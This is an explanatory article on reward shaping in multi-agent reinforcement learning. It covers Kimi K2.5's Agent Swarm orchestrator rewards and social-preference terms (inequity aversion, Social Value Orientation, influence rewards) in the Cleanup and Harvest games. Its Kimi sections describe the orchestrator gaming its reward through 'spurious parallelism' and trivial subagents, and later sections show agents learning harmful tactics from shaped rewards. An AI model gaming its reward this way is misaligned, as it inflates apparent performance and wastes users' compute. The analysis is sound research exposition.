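Kimi K2.5 can do a task alone or run what Moonshot calls an Agent Swarm. In a swarm, an orchestrator agent splits the task into subtasks and creates subagents to work on them at the same time. One subagent might check facts while another searches for papers. Kimi's launch post gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls.

Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents run on frozen earlier versions of the model, and training treats their answers as part of the orchestrator's environment. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team's technical report, explains that training them together would bring back the credit assignment problem and could make learning unstable. Other language-model systems do train all their agents jointly. Freezing the subagents avoids these problems but prevents them from adapting to how the orchestrator gives instructions.

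The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

The task outcome, r_perf, measures how well the whole system solved the task. The instantiation reward, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and the finish rate, r_finish, rewards the orchestrator when subagents complete their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ scale these two extra terms.

The Kimi Team added r_parallel to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself although it could delegate. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to divide work well may get worse results by delegating, so training on the outcome alone can teach it to stop delegating before it improves. r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents, so it keeps practising delegation.

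That reward can lead to a different failure, which the Kimi Team calls "spurious parallelism". The orchestrator creates many subagents to get the reward, without dividing the task in any meaningful way. The finish rate is meant to make this less rewarding, because subagents with senseless instructions should complete less of their work.

In this invented example, both weights are 0.2, r_parallel is the number of subagents divided by 10, r_finish is the share of subtasks completed, and r_perf is the chance of a correct answer.

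| Orchestrator's strategy | Outcome only | Outcome and instantiation | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Creates five sensible subtasks, of which 90% are completed | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Creates ten senseless subtasks, none completed, and does the work itself | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Creates ten trivial subtasks, all completed, and does the work itself | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

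If only the outcome is rewarded, the orchestrator has no incentive to try sensible delegation. Adding the instantiation reward gives senseless subtasks a higher reward than sensible ones, and adding the finish-rate reward reverses that order. But trivial subtasks then get the highest reward, because a subagent told to repeat a single word will complete its assignment, and this counts toward the finish rate as much as useful work does.

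The Kimi Team gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. In the example, this returns the rewards to those in the outcome-only column, where trivial subtasks earn nothing extra. If practice has meanwhile raised the success rate of sensible delegation from 0.55 to 0.75, delegation is the best strategy even without a bonus. If the rate is still 0.55, the orchestrator again does better working alone.

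### Critical steps

The Kimi Team also limited how long the orchestrator could take, using a measure called critical steps. It divides a task into stages. In each stage t, the orchestrator takes some steps of its own and may start a group of subagents that run in parallel. The measure counts the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest subagent only:

critical steps = sum over all stages t of (S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t))

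Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 4, 6 and 10 steps, and then one more step to write the answer. The system takes 22 steps in total but only 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 20 steps of work more evenly, into 7, 7 and 6, the number of critical steps falls to 9. A fourth subagent that wastes 5 steps does not change the number of critical steps in either case.

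With a limit of 15 critical steps, the swarm in this example can finish the task, but a single agent that has to do the 20 steps of work itself cannot. According to the launch post, the limit is meant to make working sequentially impractical. The Kimi Team also trained on tasks written to be hard to complete one step at a time within the limits, such as searching many independent sources. The prompts never told the orchestrator to delegate.

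The limit does little to discourage waste. An unnecessary subagent brings no benefit under this measure, but it counts against the limit only if it is the slowest in its group or the orchestrator needs another step to start it. A user who pays for computing time would still pay for its work.

### Gains in score and speed

The Kimi Team used three benchmarks to compare the swarm with the same model working alone. BrowseComp contains research questions that take many steps on the web to answer, and WideSearch requires gathering many pieces of information from different sources. The third is the company's own set of large tasks, such as reading more than 100 documents.

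| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 alone | Kimi K2.5 with Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Part of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp may come from subagents keeping their own working notes, which keeps the orchestrator's record of the task from filling up. A single K2.5 agent that used a simple method to discard accumulated history scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm.

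On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, with the largest advantage at the highest target score. *Kimi K2.5* presents these factors as savings in execution time, while the launch post applies them to critical steps and says they translate into a time saving of up to 4.5 times. The post also reports an 80% cut in running time in the company's internal evaluations. None of these figures measures total computation. In the BrowseComp tests, for example, the orchestrator could take 15 steps, but each subagent could take up to 100.

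The main text of the technical report and the launch post both omit the values of λ₁ and λ₂, the exact calculation of r_parallel, and the point in training when the weights reached zero. Neither gives results with one of the terms removed, or compares the trained orchestrator with an untrained one with the same ability to create subagents. The scores therefore support the system as a whole but cannot show how much the annealed terms contributed, because the step limit and the choice of training tasks also encouraged delegation.

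A published training curve shows accuracy and the amount of parallel work rising together. This fits the Kimi Team's account, but the step limit alone could produce the same curve.

### What annealing can undo and what it may leave behind

Team spirit changes how the heroes share a fixed total reward and ends close to a pure team reward. Kimi K2.5's schedule starts with rewards for delegating and removes them, so the orchestrator ends up training on the task outcome. OpenAI Five's heroes, in contrast, still received rewards for gold, health and kills at the end of training, so their reward was a proxy for winning throughout.

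Annealing can undo a behavior if the behavior lowers the reward under the final weights and the agent still tries alternatives. Kimi K2.5 should stop creating trivial subagents if they use up critical steps or lead to worse answers. If they do neither, the final reward does not discourage the orchestrator from creating them. The Kimi Team does not report how many unnecessary subagents the finished model creates.

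A leftover from an early experiment with team spirit shows that this can happen. Berner and colleagues briefly chose one of four team-spirit values at random for each game and let the heroes observe which one applied. They dropped the idea, but could not easily remove the 128 learned numbers that carried this information. A team member later set them all to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. The researchers think training had not produced this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same even though the agent won more often. They could not explain why zero worked so well.

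An agent may also stop trying an action that failed early in training. OpenAI Five had this problem with Roshan, a powerful creature that stays in one place on the map. The heroes had no chance against it at first, and by the time they were strong enough, they would already have learned never to go near it. Berner and colleagues solved this by randomizing Roshan's health in each training game, so that it was sometimes easy to kill. Slowly removing a bonus will not help if the agent has already stopped exploring the better option.

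The order of changes can also matter. Rerun's reward and skill rating fell as its heroes began to use Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. When Berner and colleagues banned the item, the rating continued to improve. They suspect that the original OpenAI Five avoided this problem because they had introduced the item only after raising team spirit to 1. They propose that Rapier made the rewards more variable and so harder to predict, but they did not test this explanation.

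Slow changes protect skills that an agent already has. In all games at the same time, Berner and colleagues gave the heroes control of Buyback, an action that a dead hero can use. The heroes used it badly, and the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it. The researchers then introduced the action in a small share of games and gradually increased that share. If the skill rating dropped, they went back and tried again more slowly.

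The Kimi Team found that its models, after training to reason within strict length limits, often kept their reasoning short even when they had room for more and the problem required it. Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between training periods with and without a limit, instead of removing the limit once. The limit applies only to problems that the model already solves often enough. In tests on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Toggle cut the length of answers by 25 to 30% with almost no loss in performance.

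## Penalties for unequal rewards in the Cleanup and Harvest games

OpenAI Five's heroes won or lost together, but in Cleanup and Harvest, two video games for studying social dilemmas, each agent keeps the apples it picks. The group does well only if some agents do unrewarded work or leave apples unpicked. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained agents on both games with a social term that lowers an agent's reward when others earn more or less than it does.

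### How the two games work

In both games, five agents walk around a grid, each seeing only a square window around itself. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field some distance from a river. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and at 40% they stop growing. Each episode starts at that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Agents get no reward for cleaning and have to leave the field to do it.

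In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. With three or more apples within two squares, an empty spot has a 5% chance per step of producing a new one, so regrowth takes about 20 steps on average. With two nearby apples it takes about 50 steps, and with one about 200. With none, the spot stays bare for the rest of the episode. An agent that takes the last apple in an area gets a reward of 1 and ends the supply there for everyone.

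Cleanup requires some agents to do work that benefits the group, while Harvest requires all agents to limit how much they take. In both games, an agent can fire a beam that reduces another agent's reward by 50 and its own by 1.

### Envy and guilt as deductions

Hughes and colleagues adapted a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain why people in experiments turn down unequal deals. In a group of N agents, the trained reward of agent i at each step is

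u_i = r_i − α/(N−1) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

where both sums run over all the other agents j. The agent's own reward at that step is r_i, and e_i is a smoothed record of its recent rewards. The α term is a deduction for being behind others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy. The β term is a deduction for being ahead, or guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

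Here is the calculation for three invented agents in Cleanup, with both terms included. A has been eating apples steadily and has just picked another, B has eaten a few, and C has been cleaning the river.

| Agent | Own reward now | Smoothed reward | Envy deduction | Guilt deduction | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.775 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 7.5 | 0.075 | −7.575 |
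| C | 0 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | −22.5 |

A leads B by 3 and C by 6, so its guilt deduction is 0.05/2 × 9. C trails the other two by the same total of 9, but its deduction is a hundred times as large. As a result, the reward C is trained on is by far the lowest, even though C does the work that the group needs.

### Why the rewards need smoothing

Fehr and Schmidt's model compares what people have at the end of a game. A Markov game gives rewards at every step, and two agents that earn the same total rarely earn it at the same steps. If one agent eats an apple at step 1 and another eats one at step 2, comparing only the current step's rewards gives a difference of one apple both times, even though their totals are equal.

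Hughes and colleagues therefore keep a running total for each agent that fades over time:

e_i(t) = γλ × e_i(t−1) + r_i(t)

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, use the same formula with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, so the total shrinks by about 11% per step. With these values, the gap at step 2 in the example is 0.11 instead of 1. An apple from 20 steps ago still counts for about 0.1.

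The smoothed reward thus approximates an agent's recent reward rather than its total over an episode. Two agents that swapped jobs halfway through a 1,000-step episode of Cleanup could finish with equal totals, even though their smoothed rewards would be unequal for nearly all of the episode.

Smoothing also increases the effect of the weights. With Demir and colleagues' values, each apple adds a total of about 9.2 to the smoothed reward over all later steps. An agent that stays ahead of every other agent therefore loses about 0.46 in reward to the guilt penalty for each extra apple, even though β is only 0.05.

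### Guilt led to cleaning and envy to fines

Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately, and guilt worked in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two came to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the collective return was high. A guilty agent can shrink its lead by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for others to eat, and Hughes and colleagues think agents learn this quickly by trial and error. Envy did not help. An envious cleaner can fine the agents in the field, but the fine doesn't clean the river or make cleaning more attractive.

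In Harvest, envy improved results much more than guilt did, because it led agents to punish each other. For example, if two agents have α = 5 and no guilt term, and the first has a smoothed reward of 2 while the second, which has been overpicking, has 4, the first loses 10 per step to envy. If the first agent fines the second, it loses 1 reward, but the second agent's smoothed reward drops to −46 and the envy deduction disappears at once. The overpicking agent learns that stripping an area leads to fines.

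One envious agent out of five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. However, each fine reduces the collective return by 51, the value of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues describe the resulting cooperation as grossly inefficient.

Guilt had only a small effect in Harvest, even when all five agents had it. In Cleanup it avoided the losses from fines, but most or all of the group had to have it, since agents without it could exploit those with it. A simplified calculation in the paper's supplement suggests that the effect of guilt also depends on how many agents already cooperate. Suppose that in the short term a defector earns 3 and a cooperator 1, and that a guilty defector loses twice its lead over the group average. If a fraction x of the group cooperates, that lead is 2x, so defecting is worth 3 − 4x. This falls below 1 only when more than half the group cooperates. Guilt cannot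 start cooperation in a group where everyone defects, because no agent is ahead of the others. Hughes and colleagues argue that several agents in Cleanup happen to cooperate early in training, while agents in Harvest first learn to defect.

Besides changing the incentives, the penalties help agents learn. Agents struggle to connect overpicking with its harm, which comes much later, but the resulting inequality appears almost immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from their timing.

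### Social Value Orientation: a target angle

Kevin McKee and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, borrowed a different idea from psychology. Social Value Orientation describes how a person would like to see rewards divided between themselves and others. In their version, an agent computes an angle from its own smoothed reward and the average of the others':

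θ = arctan(others' average ÷ own)

Its trained reward is then

own reward − w × |target angle − θ|

A target of 0° means that the agent should get all the reward, 45° means equal shares, and 90° means that the others should get all the reward.

For the three invented agents above, the formula gives quite different results from the inequity penalties. A has 6 and the others average 1.5, so its angle is 14°. C has 0 and the others average 4.5, so its angle is 90°. B has 3 and the others also average 3, so its angle is 45°. With a target of 45°, B receives no penalty, although A has twice as much as B and C has nothing. Multiplying all the rewards by ten, to 60, 30 and 0, would leave the angles unchanged but make the inequity penalties ten times as large.

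### Mixed and uniform populations

McKee and colleagues tested whether agents should all have the same target. They trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with its apples in separate patches, and drew five agents at random for each episode. In uniform populations, every agent had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, the targets had a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. Equality in the table is 1 when every agent earns the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

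| Population | HarvestPatch, collective return | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, collective return | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

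The uniform 90° populations earned a lot of reward, but a few agents received most of it. This inequality follows from the targets, because an agent is at 90° when it gets no reward from apples and the others get some, so some agents have to eat apples for the rest to meet their target. Most agents did the prosocial work and got their reward from the social term, while a few specialised in eating.

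McKee and colleagues make this criticism of uniform reward sharing in general. They call the pattern a variant of the lazy agent problem, in which some agents stop learning the individual task and do the prosocial work regardless of what the others do. They regard this as a failure of training because such an agent has learned only half the game. If a random draw puts five dedicated cleaners together, nobody harvests. To capture this, they also compared populations by median return, which stays low when a few agents take all the reward. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 for mixed populations and 4.2 for uniform ones.

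These figures are weaker evidence for mixing than they seem to be. McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 60° or 75°, where the mixed populations did best in Cleanup, so the advantage may come from the average target rather than the variety. The only average that both types share is 45°. At that average, the mixed populations earned somewhat more in HarvestPatch, but the difference was well within the variation between runs, and both types earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, those with a wider spread of targets had slightly higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but there was no significant relationship in Cleanup.

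Agents still divided the labour when their targets varied. In one successful mixed population per game, McKee and colleagues found that agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river, left more endangered apples alone and kept further away from others. They also tended to start cleaning while apples were still in view. Three years later, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) still described the link between varied preferences and varied behaviour as under-explored, especially where agents face unfamiliar partners.

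### When agents' rewards are hidden or not comparable

Both kinds of term depend on other agents' rewards, so Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe everyone's smoothed reward at every step. Using either kind also assumes that equal rewards mean equally good behaviour, which is reasonable only if the agents are alike.

Demir and colleagues found that two social reward terms, inequity penalties and Social Value Orientation, gave agents a reason to behave worse when agents earned unequal rewards per apple. In their version of Harvest, five agents get 0.5 per apple and five get 1.5, and the beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. Low-reward agents with the inequity penalties fell behind whatever they did and eventually stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. With Social Value Orientation, the low-reward agents learned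 to aim the beam at high-reward agents, because removing them brings the rewards closer together.

Demir and colleagues propose three changes. The first rescales each agent's smoothed reward to its own range:

(current value − lowest value so far) ÷ (highest value so far − lowest value so far)

If a low-reward agent has ranged from 0 to 2 and now stands at 1, and a high-reward agent has ranged from 0 to 6 and stands at 3, both score 0.5 and neither is penalized. The second change gives each type of agent its own multiplier on the social term, so agents with more influence on the game face larger deductions. With the third change, agents no longer need to see everyone, because they tell those within view how they are doing and pass on what they last heard about the rest.

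With all three changes, the low-reward agents no longer singled out the high-reward ones, and cooperation emerged faster in both Harvest and Coins, a game in which two agents can take each other's coins. The main comparisons apply the three changes together, so they don't show how much each contributes. Because the rescaling bases an agent's range on what it has earned, an agent that others have always kept away from the apples would have a low maximum and could look as if it were doing well.

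Another way to deal with hidden rewards is to infer them from behaviour. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) assume that each agent maximises its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others, and try to infer both the agents' own rewards and λ. Watching a single group doesn't give enough information, because an agent might help another out of altruism or because it wants the same result for itself. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching the agents in several different groups can resolve this ambiguity, provided that the agents behave differently enough in each. One extra agent is enough to form the groups.

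Even then, the method recovers each agent's own reward only up to an unknown constant. As with potential-based shaping, adding a constant does not change the best choice of an agent that maximises a weighted sum of rewards. But the inequity penalties and the target angle depend on how the agents' reward levels compare, so an unknown constant could make the poorest agent appear to be the richest. Villin and Dimitrakakis's model also assumes that the agents already know one another's rewards, so it is more useful to an outside observer than to the agents. They tested it on randomly generated games and on Overcooked.

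### Weights that have to be found again for each game

Hughes and colleagues found their values of α and β by trying many combinations, and later work suggests that such values do not transfer between games. Demir and colleagues ran their own search and used an envy weight of 3 in Harvest and 0.05 in Coins. Their guilt weight was 0.05 in Harvest and 0.1 in Coins, so the envy weight was sixty times the guilt weight in Harvest but only half of it in Coins. Their weight for Social Value Orientation was five times as large in Harvest as in Coins. The multipliers for different types of agent add more numbers to set by hand.

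Choosing the weight using only one kind of population can also bias comparisons with others. McKee and colleagues chose w = 0.2 for HarvestPatch and w = 0.1 for Cleanup because these values gave uniform populations with a 90° target the highest collective return. They then used the same weights for every other population. The 45° populations earned almost nothing in Cleanup, but they might have done better with a weight chosen for them.

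### Equality with fewer apples for everyone

Like Urgun and Gungor's payoff imbalance, the inequity penalties are zero whenever all agents earn the same amount, however small. In a group of two with α = 5, if one agent has 3 and the other has 5, the first agent is trained on a reward of 3 − 5 × 2 = −7. If neither agent had anything, that reward would be 0.

Hughes and colleagues saw agents act on this preference in a small side experiment. Two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that destroyed the richer one's remaining apples. Pressing the button earned the poorer agent no apples, so selfish agents had no reason to press it, but envious agents pressed it anyway.

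Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, found a milder form of this in Cleanup. They trained pairs of agents in a harder version in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. The table gives averages over ten runs. An agent counts as a cleaner if it uses the cleaning action at least 50 times in a 1,000-step episode.

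| Trained reward | Runs in which both agents clean | Collective return per episode | Equality | Cleaning actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 120 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Team average | 0 of 10 | 180 | 0.06 | 280 |
| Inequity penalties | 2 of 10 | 140 | 0.60 | 170 |
| Altruism with fairness | 9 of 10 | 310 | 0.77 | 300 |

The inequity penalties almost doubled equality compared with selfish agents but did not increase cleaning. According to Wei and colleagues, the agent in the orchard mostly left some of its apples to its partner. Pairs trained on the team average cleaned much more, but one agent did all the cleaning in every run.

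The last row is Wei and colleagues' own method. It combines the two agents' expected future returns in one formula:

u = (a × own^ρ + (1−a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. Lower values of ρ favour equal returns. Wei and colleagues used ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. They set a = 0.3 in both games, which gives the partner's return more weight than the agent's own. The following values come from the formula with the Cleanup settings.

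| Own return and partner's return | Weighted sum (ρ = 1) | With ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 and 8 | 5.6 | 1.3 |

Under the weighted sum, an agent with a = 0.3 prefers to give its partner everything, so altruistic agents end up specializing. With ρ = 0.2, it prefers an even split. It never prefers that both get nothing, because the formula's value rises whenever either agent gains.

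Varying the two settings separately in Cleanup gave results that fit this explanation. Putting more weight on the partner's reward increased cleaning, but equality collapsed when an agent's own reward had very little weight. Lowering ρ spread the rewards and the work more evenly without changing the total amount of cleaning. In Harvest, the method's collective return was 720 per episode, compared with 580 for the team average and 430 for the inequity penalties. Equality was at least 0.88 for every method, so a fairness term could improve it only slightly. The main comparisons involved only two agents, and those in Harvest used a single random seed.

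### Adding up logarithms instead of rewards

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to larger groups. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected return plus the sum of the logarithms of the others' expected returns, multiplied by its altruism level. Raising an agent from 1 apple to 2 then counts as much as raising another from 50 to 100.

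Seven agents were trained in Cleanup with a = 1, so that they all had the same objective, and compared with agents trained on the plain sum of returns. When the objective used logarithms, the group ate about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. With the plain sum, the group ate about 40, only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfect equality, was close to 0.8.

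Agents trained to maximise the total reward earned only a third as much as the group that shared evenly, so they must have failed to learn how to maximise it. Xu and colleagues' explanation amounts to poor credit assignment. The logarithmic version divides each agent's learning signal by that agent's expected return, which reduces the noise from high earners. A better learning algorithm might therefore close much of the gap, and Xu and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with stronger ones. Their episodes lasted only 100 steps, and they note that seven agents put too little pressure on the apple supply to make it scarce.

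Full altruism (a level of 1) was also the worst setting for the paper's own method, because the credit problem returned in a weaker form. Of the levels tested, agents collected the most apples at 0.7. At 0.2, they were too selfish to coordinate the cleaning.

Logarithms deal with part of the comparability problem. If one agent gets 0.5 per apple and another 1.5, the difference only adds a constant to each logarithm, so it doesn't affect what the agents should do. But returns now have to be positive, and the altruism level that a game requires depends on where zero lies. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the 0 has no logarithm. With 1 added to every payoff, Xu and colleagues' formula makes cooperating the better reply to a cooperator from a = 0.29. With 2 added, the threshold is 0.37. Without logarithms, it is 0.67 in every version.

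The plain sum and the sum of logarithms belong to a family called α-fairness. Its single parameter, α, is unrelated to the envy weight and sets how much priority the worst-off get. It is 0 for the plain sum and 1 for the sum of logarithms, and when it is very large, almost only the lowest return matters. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) tests values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in Cleanup and Harvest, using a learning method intended to have the theoretical guarantees that Xu and colleagues' method lacks.

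*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) uses α-fairness to evaluate four agents in Harvest, two of which start near the apples and two farther away. Its method adjusts the learning updates when individual and collective objectives conflict, and it scored higher than the alternatives at every value of α tested. Agents trained with inequity penalties learned only a little. Agents trained on the collective objective learned to pick sustainably, but the two that started near the apples earned more than the other two.

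## Paying agents for influencing one another

Inequity penalties and target angles require every agent to know the others' rewards. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) proposed a social term that depends only on the others' actions and rewards an agent for changing its neighbours' behaviour. The paper tested it in the same two games, Cleanup and Harvest.

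### Measuring a neighbour's reaction

Suppose an agent walks to the orchard and a neighbour follows. The neighbour might have gone there anyway. The influence reward therefore compares how likely the neighbour was to go, given what the agent did, with how likely it would have been on average over everything the agent could have done instead. The full reward of agent k is

trained reward = α × own reward + β × influence reward

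influence reward = Σ D_KL( p(a_j | a_k) ‖ p(a_j) )

where the sum runs over the neighbours j. The first set of probabilities, p(a_j | a_k), describes what neighbour j does next after agent k's actual action. The second, p(a_j), averages j's probabilities over all of k's possible actions in the same situation, weighting each action by how likely k was to take it. It describes how j would act if it took no notice of k.

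D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each of the neighbour's actions, one divides the first probability by the second, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by the first probability. The divergence is the sum of the results. It is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise.

For example, a neighbour can either go to the orchard or stay at the river. The agent is equally likely to walk to the orchard or to stand still. If it walks, the neighbour goes with probability 0.9, and if it stands still, with probability 0.3. The average is 0.6, so walking earns

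0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

| Agent's action | Neighbour goes to the orchard | Neighbour stays at the river | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the orchard | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.226 |
| Stands still | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.184 |
| Average of the two | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.205 |

Standing still also earns a reward, because it makes the neighbour less likely to go. But an agent that always walked to the orchard would earn nothing, since the average would then also be 0.9. To earn the influence reward, an agent has to vary its actions in ways that others respond to. Jaques and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much one agent's action reveals about the other's.

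### Reading the neighbours' policies or predicting them

The calculation depends on how likely a neighbour would have been to take each action if the agent had acted differently. In the basic version, a central training program gets these probabilities directly from the neighbour's policy, the network that chooses its actions. Influencers act first, and their neighbours see what they chose before acting, even when the influencer is outside their normal field of view. To avoid circular influence, only agents without the influence reward can be influenced. The best results came with one influencer among the five agents in Cleanup and three influencers in Harvest.

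Another version removes the central program. Each agent trains a second network, called a model of other agents, to predict what everyone else will do next. It uses these predictions to calculate its own influence reward. Because the model predicts reactions one step later, all five agents can influence one another.

Jaques and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model makes the reward noisy. The divergence is never negative, so the errors do not simply cancel out. If a neighbour goes to the orchard with probability 0.6 whatever the agent does, the agent has no influence. But if the agent's model predicts 0.7 after the agent walks and 0.5 after it stands still, the agent receives about 0.02 for either action. With four such neighbours and the weight of 2.5 that worked best in Harvest, this spurious reward equals about a fifth of an apple per step.

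The model also has less information than the neighbour it predicts. Its input is limited to what the agent observes, so it has to infer what the neighbour sees and remembers. Suppose a neighbour follows the agent only when the neighbour cannot see the apples. A model that cannot distinguish this case from the one where the neighbour can see them will predict something in between, so the reward will be too high when the apples are visible to the neighbour and too low when they are not. Predictions are also likely to be worse for actions the agent has rarely tried, and the comparison depends on those too.

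To limit these errors, Jaques and colleagues reward an agent only for influencing neighbours it can see. They acknowledge that this may encourage agents to stay close together, but consider that reasonable because people also seek company. The model predicts only one step ahead, so its errors cannot compound as they can in longer plans. Jaques and colleagues do not report how accurate the models were, so the amount of error in the reward is unknown.

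### Higher returns, but no version won both games

A third version gives the agents a communication channel. At every step, each agent sends one symbol from a small set, and the others receive it at the next step. The influence reward trains only the part of the network that chooses symbols, while the agent's own reward trains the part that chooses actions.

Jaques and colleagues compared each version with a control that had the same network and information but no influence reward. They also compared all three with selfish agents and with the results that Hughes and colleagues had reported for inequity penalties. These are the collective returns at the end of training:

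| Trained reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity penalties | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, using the neighbours' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using learned models | 392 | 588 |

All three influence versions beat the selfish agents and generally beat their own controls, but none beat the inequity penalties in both games. The version with learned models did best in Cleanup and worst of the three in Harvest. Prediction errors could explain its poor Harvest result, but so could its larger number of influencers, the delay before a reaction counts, or the limit on which neighbours count.

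The returns come from the best settings that a random search found, each trained five times. Jaques and colleagues left out Harvest runs in which an agent never learned to pick apples. These runs had very high collective returns because one fewer agent was depleting the supply. As a check, they multiplied the collective return by a measure of equality, and the influence agents still scored higher than their controls.

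Heemskerk's (2020) master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reports less encouraging results. Heemskerk tested a reward that combines curiosity with empowerment; Jaques and colleagues class their influence reward as a form of empowerment. Using a different learning algorithm, PPO, in the same two games, Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that such rewards changed the outcome. PPO failed to learn Harvest at all. Heemskerk did not tune the settings, so the results do not refute the earlier ones, but they suggest that the benefit depends on careful tuning.

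### An agent that signals by moving

Jaques and colleagues watched recordings of high-scoring agents to find out how influence had helped. In one Cleanup group, only one agent had the influence reward. It stood still except when going after an apple, while the other four wandered about waiting for apples to grow.

The other agents could tell from the influencer's movements whether apples were available. In one recorded moment, the influencer set off towards an apple that a nearby agent could not see, and the nearby agent changed its plans. In another, the influencer stayed away from the orchard, which signalled to an agent cleaning the river that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this signalling to the waggle dance of bees, and they saw a similar effect in Harvest.

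This behaviour fits the formula because an agent that moves only for apples makes each step informative. If it wandered all the time, its neighbours would have no reason to react to any particular step. It loses little reward by standing still when there are no apples to eat.

### Agents trained for the group left some with nothing

In an appendix, Jaques and colleagues trained agents on a mix of own and collective reward, without any influence reward. Each agent's trained reward was

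own reward + η × sum of the other agents' own rewards

They searched values of η from 0 to 2, and 0.85 worked best in both Cleanup and Harvest. As they had expected, these agents reached a higher collective return in both games, but divided it very unequally. In Cleanup, every solution in the search with a collective return above 20 left at least one agent with a zero or negative return. For comparison, selfish agents reached a collective return of 89.

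The formula gives the agents little incentive to share the cleaning. Suppose one agent cleans all the time and the other four collect 25 apples each. The cleaner's trained reward is 0.85 × 100 = 85, and each of the others gets 25 + 0.85 × 75 = 88.75. If all five took turns and collected 20 each, everyone would get 88. The cleaner's trained reward would rise by only 3, although its own return would go from 0 to 20. Wei and colleagues' pairs, trained on the team average, later split the work in the same way.

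The appendix does not establish whether the influence reward is better than the mixed reward. Jaques and colleagues omit the mixed-reward agents from their table of final returns and do not directly compare equality within the two groups. The clearest advantage of the influence reward is that it requires no information about other agents' rewards.

### Influence can be harmful

The main objection to the influence reward is that an agent can change another agent's behaviour without helping it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the reward encourages an effect on others "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets". In the orchard example, the influence reward is still 0.226 if the agent blocks a narrow path and the neighbour turns back with probability 0.9.

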